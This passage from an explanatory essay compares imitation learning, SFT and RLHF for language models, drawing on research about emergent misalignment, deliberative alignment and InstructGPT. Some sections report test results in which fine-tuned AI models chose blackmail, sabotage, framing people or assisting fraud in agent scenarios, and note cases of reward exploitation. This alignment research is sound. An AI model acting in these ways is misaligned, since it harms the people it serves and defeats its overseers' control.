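The effect varies enormously between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets and tested them for eight kinds of misbehavior, using 3,202 test items and leaving out any from the same area as the training data. Their score is

(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

so a rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. The averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts scored near zero.

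Both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, which may explain part of its score. The fine-tuning method left much of Qwen3.8-27B's network unchanged, which may explain why the model hardly changed. The usual measure is also unreliable. On the eight questions most studies use, the insecure-code data produced no misalignment on average, yet it raised the discrimination score by 0.18.

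Reports of quick repairs call for similar caution. Wang and colleagues reduced their insecure-code model's misalignment to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well, but left the model more likely to write insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports almost immediate realignment, but attributes it largely to differences in the length of the training answers. How far the misalignment spreads is at least partly predictable. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's activations on test questions before the harmful fine-tuning helped predict its alignment scores afterwards.

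The inertia problem in cloned cars is a simpler kind of unwanted generalization than emergent misalignment, because the situations involved shared an input, a speed of zero. A network trained only on careful driving also has no examples of reckless driving to imitate. The robot model π0.7 might be a closer counterpart, since its demonstrations are labeled as good or clumsy. If engineers fine-tuned it on clumsy shirt folding labeled as good, it might become clumsier at making espresso too. This experiment would help show whether emergent misalignment is specific to language or can arise in any model that has learned a wide range of behavior.

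### Demonstrations that include reasons

An example answer shows a model what to do in one situation, but the model has to infer the general rule from what the examples have in common. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that makes the rules explicit. OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without safety data. It then added written safety rules to each prompt, collected answers whose reasoning referred to them, and removed the rules from the prompts. SFT on these examples taught the model to recall and apply the rules without seeing them in the prompt. Finally, RL with a reward model that had access to the rules improved the model's reasoning.

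OpenAI reports that this training generalized strongly to unfamiliar safety scenarios. Its o1 model was better than GPT-4o at refusing harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones. But o1, unlike GPT-4o, could reason before answering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules.

Anthropic's experiments separate actions from reasons more directly. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in test scenarios.

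| Additional training data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| The AI resists temptations much like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenario, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More data of that kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

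Training on about 10,000 demonstrations of the right action, in situations very similar to the tests, removed less than a third of the misbehavior. Training on advice data, in which the user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it, worked far better even though this data was much less like the tests. It also gave the best result on a broader assessment of misbehavior.

The reasons in these answers may not explain the whole difference. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write the answers under special instructions and, for the advice data, revise each one to fit Anthropic's written principles. Without that revision, misbehavior rose to 19%. The revision could have improved more than the answers' reasoning.

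In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) kept the demonstrations the same and changed only the reasons given for them. They first trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents explaining the same cheese preferences. The first copy's documents attributed the preferences to affordability, and the second's to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats about cheese. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions.

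The method was then tested on agents in blackmail-style scenarios, with fine-tuning data that contained only short conversations. The comparison with reasoning follows the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage of deliberative alignment.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, misbehavior | Qwen3-32B, misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents explaining the principles, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

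The advantage may shrink with more data. When Li and colleagues used up to 80,000 demonstrations, those with reasoning caught up on Qwen3-32B, and both methods brought misbehavior close to zero. They also compared ways of writing the principles. Given only the rules, Qwen2.5-32B misused its own rules to justify harm in 20% of cases. More detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the reasons behind the rules reduced it to 2%.

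Most of these results come from a few families of test scenario, and laboratories often tested their own models. Frontier models acting as agents still fail in other scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report four further kinds of failure, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### Which gaps more demonstrations can fill

As with robots, more demonstrations help most when they add kinds of situations missing from the data. Adding descriptions of tools to Anthropic's chat-based RL tasks slightly improved behavior in agent tests, even though the tasks never required the tools. Developers need to deliberately construct examples of bad starts, because good writers don't produce them and well-trained models rarely do.

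Demonstrations that include reasons seem to generalize further than actions alone, probably because the model can learn from the reasons which features of an example matter. But because language models can generalize from a few examples, errors in the data are more dangerous than in driving, where a bad recording mostly affects similar situations. Developers therefore need to check both whether new demonstrations fix the intended gap and how they change behavior on very different subjects.

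## Can demonstrations alone convey what good behavior is?

Demonstrations show what an expert did, but not which departures from it matter. Suppose a demonstrated answer tells a patient to take two tablets. The training loss depends only on how likely the model is to write "two". It doesn't depend on whether the model's other likely choice is "2", which means the same, or "twenty", which could kill the patient. Behavior cloning also trains a model only to match the demonstrator. If a writer produces an excellent answer one time in ten, a perfect imitation of that writer does too.

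A reward can in principle fix both problems, because it can give "two" and "2" the same score, penalize "twenty" heavily, and give higher scores to answers better than any the writer produced. But someone has to specify the reward. Sun and van der Schaar note that good driving was hard to express as a reward in ALVINN's day, and that helpfulness and harmlessness are similarly hard to quantify. A policy can also exploit a flawed reward, as the simulated cars did when they drove around the red-light line.

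### InstructGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the reward from human judgments, so nobody has to write it as a formula. OpenAI's early comparison of RLHF with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human demonstrations used GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how about 40 contractors helped turn GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT.

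1. The contractors wrote answers for about 13,000 prompts, and SFT on these gave a first assistant.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine answers, most of which came from SFT models. A *reward model* learned to predict the rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning then trained the assistant on 31,000 prompts, with the reward model scoring its answers and no further human labels.

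The reward model gives each answer a score r, and its training minimizes

−log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A lead of one point means the model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a lead of three points means 95%.

When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to the SFT model's 73.4% of the time. The SFT model, trained on 13,000 examples, was still a big improvement on GPT-3. It also did slightly better than versions of GPT-3 trained on about a million less relevant examples from public language datasets.

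SFT also did well on some other tests. The table compares the largest models. Only the TruthfulQA prompts included examples, which were six sample questions with answers. "RLHF alone" means InstructGPT without its further training on some of GPT-3's pretraining text.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF alone | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
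| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Questions in a dialogue (QuAC) | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 | 41.6 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

RLHF made the model much more truthful on questions that invite misconceptions, but without the pretraining text it lost more of its other abilities than SFT did. SFT also did better when the answer had to stick to information in the prompt. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of InstructGPT, reports that InstructGPT makes up facts less often than GPT-3, with rates of 17.2% for InstructGPT, 41.4% for GPT-3 and 7.8% for the SFT model. Answer length may explain part of this, because contractors' answers to their own prompts averaged 38 tokens, and a short answer contains fewer claims that could be made up. Lin, Gao and colleagues later found causes of hallucination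 in both SFT and RL.

The 73.4% figure doesn't isolate the effect of replacing demonstrations with comparisons. Contractors wrote 89% of the prompts for the demonstrations, while customers wrote 80% of the prompts for the rankings and all of those for RL. The test prompts also came from customers, so they were more like the prompts used in RLHF. RLHF used the rankings in addition to the demonstrations, and Ouyang and colleagues' result doesn't show how well the model would have done if the contractors had spent the same labor writing more answers. Most of the judges were people whose preferences had been used to train the reward model, although a separate group of contractors had similar preferences.

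### Comparisons as cheap on-policy feedback

Like DAgger, ranking a model's own answers gives the model feedback on states it reached itself, but it requires much less work from the expert. DAgger would need 500 labels for a 500-token answer, while a person who ranks two answers makes one judgment and doesn't have to know how to write either. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

Comparisons can also train a model to outperform the people who judge it. If the model writes an excellent answer one time in ten, nine independent attempts will include at least one 61% of the time. A person who can recognize that answer can teach the model to write more like it, even if they rarely write one themselves.

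However, a ranking contains little information. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a full ranking provides at most about 18 bits, and it doesn't show where a bad answer went wrong. The reward model makes up for this by generalizing. It scored about 256,000 answers during InstructGPT's RL training, far more than the contractors could have ranked in the same time.

The feedback also stops being fully on-policy at this stage, because people ranked answers from earlier models, and RL moves the assistant's answers further and further from those the reward model learned from. Mistakes in people's judgments carry over too. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, for example by writing that nobody can accurately predict what a cannonball would do to a pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told contractors to reward humility and the reward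 model learned to favor hedging.

### When judging is easier than writing

A reward model contains no information about human preferences beyond the comparisons it trained on, and sampling more answers from the assistant doesn't add any. So it is puzzling that RLHF often works better than training the assistant directly on the same comparisons. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two methods give the same policy under ideal conditions, where reward models and policies can represent the same set of scoring rules and training finds the best solution in both cases.

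They then tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. The direct method was DPO, which scores summaries using the policy's own token probabilities and trains the policy to score the preferred one higher. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a separate reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. Both versions used the same human comparisons, starting model and training settings. Contrary to the theorem, the online version's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, with GPT-4o as the judge.

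Swamy and colleagues argue that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a network can learn to judge from fewer examples. RL then has to consider only policies that do well under some simple judge. In their maze example, a learner can judge a route if it knows where the goal and the walls are, but to choose a route it needs to know the best direction at every point.

Several results fit this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked out the best summary nearly as well as one the same size as the policy. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples just make training easier. Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the advantage would disappear when judging was as hard as writing, and tested this in two ways.

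- With summaries of only two words, online training improved the win rate by about 1 percentage point at most.
- They also scored summaries by how many words they shared, in order, with one particular human summary. A judge then needs to know that summary, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it. Online training gave no improvement.

Neither test is decisive. Two-word summaries also leave almost no room for errors to compound, so the first view of language models predicts the same result. In the second test, the reward model had to predict what the human summary contained, so its feedback may just have been poor. But the explanation accounts for why comparisons can work better through a reward model even though the reward model adds no information.

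### Generalization and forgetting

RL may also affect a model's other behavior less than SFT does. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks. In a card game, it had to combine four cards to make 24, with jacks, queens and kings all counting as 10. In a navigation task, it followed a route using compass directions. They then tested it with different rules, which the prompt explained, or with different images. RL and SFT used the same amount of compute and started from the same model, which had already had some SFT.

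| Test | Before | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, face cards now 11, 12 and 13 | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images, same new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation in text, "left" and "right" instead of compass directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation with images, same new directions | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards as images, different color of suit | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
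| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The scores for new directions are for single steps. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% shows that the model could already follow "left" and "right" and that further SFT on compass directions destroyed this ability, rather than just failing to teach a new rule. RL's reward also came only from the original rules, so it contained no more information about the new ones than the demonstrations did. RL seems to have helped largely because it preserved what the model could already do.

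RL training also had the model revise its answers after feedback from a checking program. On the text card game, RL improved performance on the new rules by 6.0 percentage points with ten attempts per problem but only 0.5 with one. RL still depended on SFT. Without it, the base model's output was so rambling that the program couldn't find its answers, and every RL run failed. RL also couldn't restore a model's performance after too much SFT.

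In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget when trained with RL and with SFT. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on math, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. When both methods reached the same performance on the new task, the models trained with RL had kept nearly all of their old abilities, while those trained with SFT had lost many. The RL reward was based only on whether the model succeeded, and the training used no KL penalty.

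Their explanation is that SFT also corrects deviations that don't matter. In a smaller experiment, a network had to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one. Suppose the network initially answers "4" 60% of the time, "2" 30% of the time and an odd digit the remaining 10%. RL has to shift only the 10% of probability on odd digits, because the reward treats "4" and "2" as equally good. If the demonstrator always writes "8", SFT has to shift almost all the probability, although most of that change doesn't improve accuracy. The further the network's answers on the new task moved from its original ones, as measured by KL divergence, the more it forgot about a separate task of recognizing clothes. This measure explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small experiment and 71% in the language models.

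SFT could avoid the problem with the right demonstrations. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels closest to the network's original answers, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on an RL-trained model's answers matched RL. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that SFT did less damage when the teacher was derived from the student's own starting model. Human writers can't easily provide such demonstrations because they don't know which of many good answers the model was most likely to write.

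Researchers disagree about why RL stays closer to the original model. In a study published at about the same time, Lai and colleagues credited RL's use of wrong answers as negative examples. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by separately varying whether a method used the model's own answers and whether it used negative examples. They found that RL stays closer because it trains on the model's own answers.

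The finding in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* shouldn't be read as a general law. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for the cause in the training data and proposes filtering SFT examples to close the generalization gap in vision-language models. It also notes that SFT on a stronger model's answers can beat RL at reasoning in relatively small models.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

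*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to get the benefits of a reward without asking people for comparisons. It looks for a reward that would explain why the expert acted as the demonstrations show, then trains a policy on it. A common version assumes that the expert chooses a run with probability

P(run) = exp(r(run)) / Σ exp(r(other run)), summed over all possible runs.

To make the demonstrations probable, training has to raise their reward and lower that of other runs, especially those the current policy produces. Training therefore alternates between updating the reward model and updating the policy. The reward model learns to score the expert's runs above new runs from the current policy, and RL then trains the policy to earn a higher score.

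This lets the learner practice in states it reached itself, without needing an expert to label them. Waymo used a closely related method, closed-loop imitation, in which a second network learned to distinguish the policy's driving from a human's. The resulting policy failed less often than one trained by behavior cloning. Sun and van der Schaar explain that such methods require a model of how actions change the state. Driving needs a simulator for this, while the model is trivial for text.

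Inverse RL can also surpass the expert if the reward it finds is simpler than the expert's behavior. For example, a driver who usually takes the shortest route but sometimes misses a turn mostly acts as if shorter trips were better. A policy trained to keep trips short would not miss the turns. But demonstrations often fit several rewards. A driver who stops at every red light may be avoiding cross traffic or obeying the law, and these goals can lead to different behavior at an empty junction at night.

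For language models, Swamy and colleagues cite four studies from 2024 and 2025 in which interactive training on demonstrations beat ordinary SFT. One of the methods, SPIN, treats each human answer as the winner of a comparison with the model's own answer. Swamy and colleagues proved that a simplified version of SPIN makes the same updates as SFT on average. Like SFT, it raises the probability of the human answer. It also lowers the probability of the model's answers in proportion to how often the model writes them, but this effect cancels out on average because probabilities sum to 1. Training on the model's own answers is therefore not enough to make inverse RL better than SFT. Swamy and colleagues attribute the advantage to learning a judge that is simpler than the model that writes the answers.

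### Two uses of a KL penalty

RLHF and Cornelisse and colleagues' self-play driving both combine a reward with a penalty for departing from a policy that learned from demonstrations. InstructGPT's RL training, leaving aside the pretraining text, maximizes

E[r(answer) − β log(π(answer) / π_SFT(answer))],

averaged over the assistant's own answers, with β = 0.02. An answer that scores one point more can therefore justify a log ratio of up to 50. In a 100-token answer, that would allow every token to be about 1.65 times as likely as under the SFT model.

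| | InstructGPT | Self-play driving |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | SFT on answers to 13,000 prompts | Behavior cloning on 30 minutes of driving |
| Source of the reward | Human rankings for 33,000 prompts | A simple formula for reaching the goal, crashes and leaving the road |
| Policy at the start of RL | The SFT model | An untrained network |
| What the penalty mainly protects | The reliability of the reward model's scores | Human driving customs |
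| What it penalizes most | Answers the reference would almost never write | Avoiding actions the reference often takes |

In RLHF, the penalty guards against errors in the reward. The reward model is most reliable for answers like those people ranked, so the penalty discourages the assistant from moving far from them to get a higher score. In driving, the simulator can detect every crash, but the reward omits customs that are part of the goal, such as who normally yields, and the anchor supplies them.

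The last row of the table follows from the direction of the KL divergence. The driving penalty is a forward KL, which pushes the policy to cover everything the anchor does. InstructGPT uses a reverse KL, so if two answers are equally likely under the anchor, an assistant that always chooses the same one incurs a penalty of only β log 2, or about 0.014. RLHF can therefore make answers less varied with little penalty.

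InstructGPT's penalty did not reliably protect the model's other abilities. Contractors gave poor ratings to models trained with the penalty coefficient β at 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. Even at 2, a hundred times the usual value, the penalty didn't fully reverse the losses in reading comprehension, and the reward fell significantly. Mixing pretraining text into the training data worked better. This counts against a simple reading of *RL's Razor*, because it suggests that staying close to the original model on the new task isn't always enough to prevent forgetting.

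The driving experiment used only half an hour of human data, but that doesn't mean half an hour of written answers would be enough for RLHF. The cars learned most of their skill from a reward that stays accurate however much they practice. InstructGPT had already learned most of its skill from human text, and OpenAI estimates that its later training used less than 2% of the computing and data used in pretraining. RLHF needs human data mainly to determine which answers are better, and it may need more as the assistant changes.

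Mathematics and programming are closer to the driving case, because software can check many of the answers. In Chu and colleagues' card game, SFT taught the model a usable format, and RL with a checking program then improved its play. A small set of human answers might be enough to anchor a model's style while it practices on problems with checkable solutions. No program can check whether advice to a grieving user is kind and honest, so developers need human judgment for both the reward and the reference policy in such cases.
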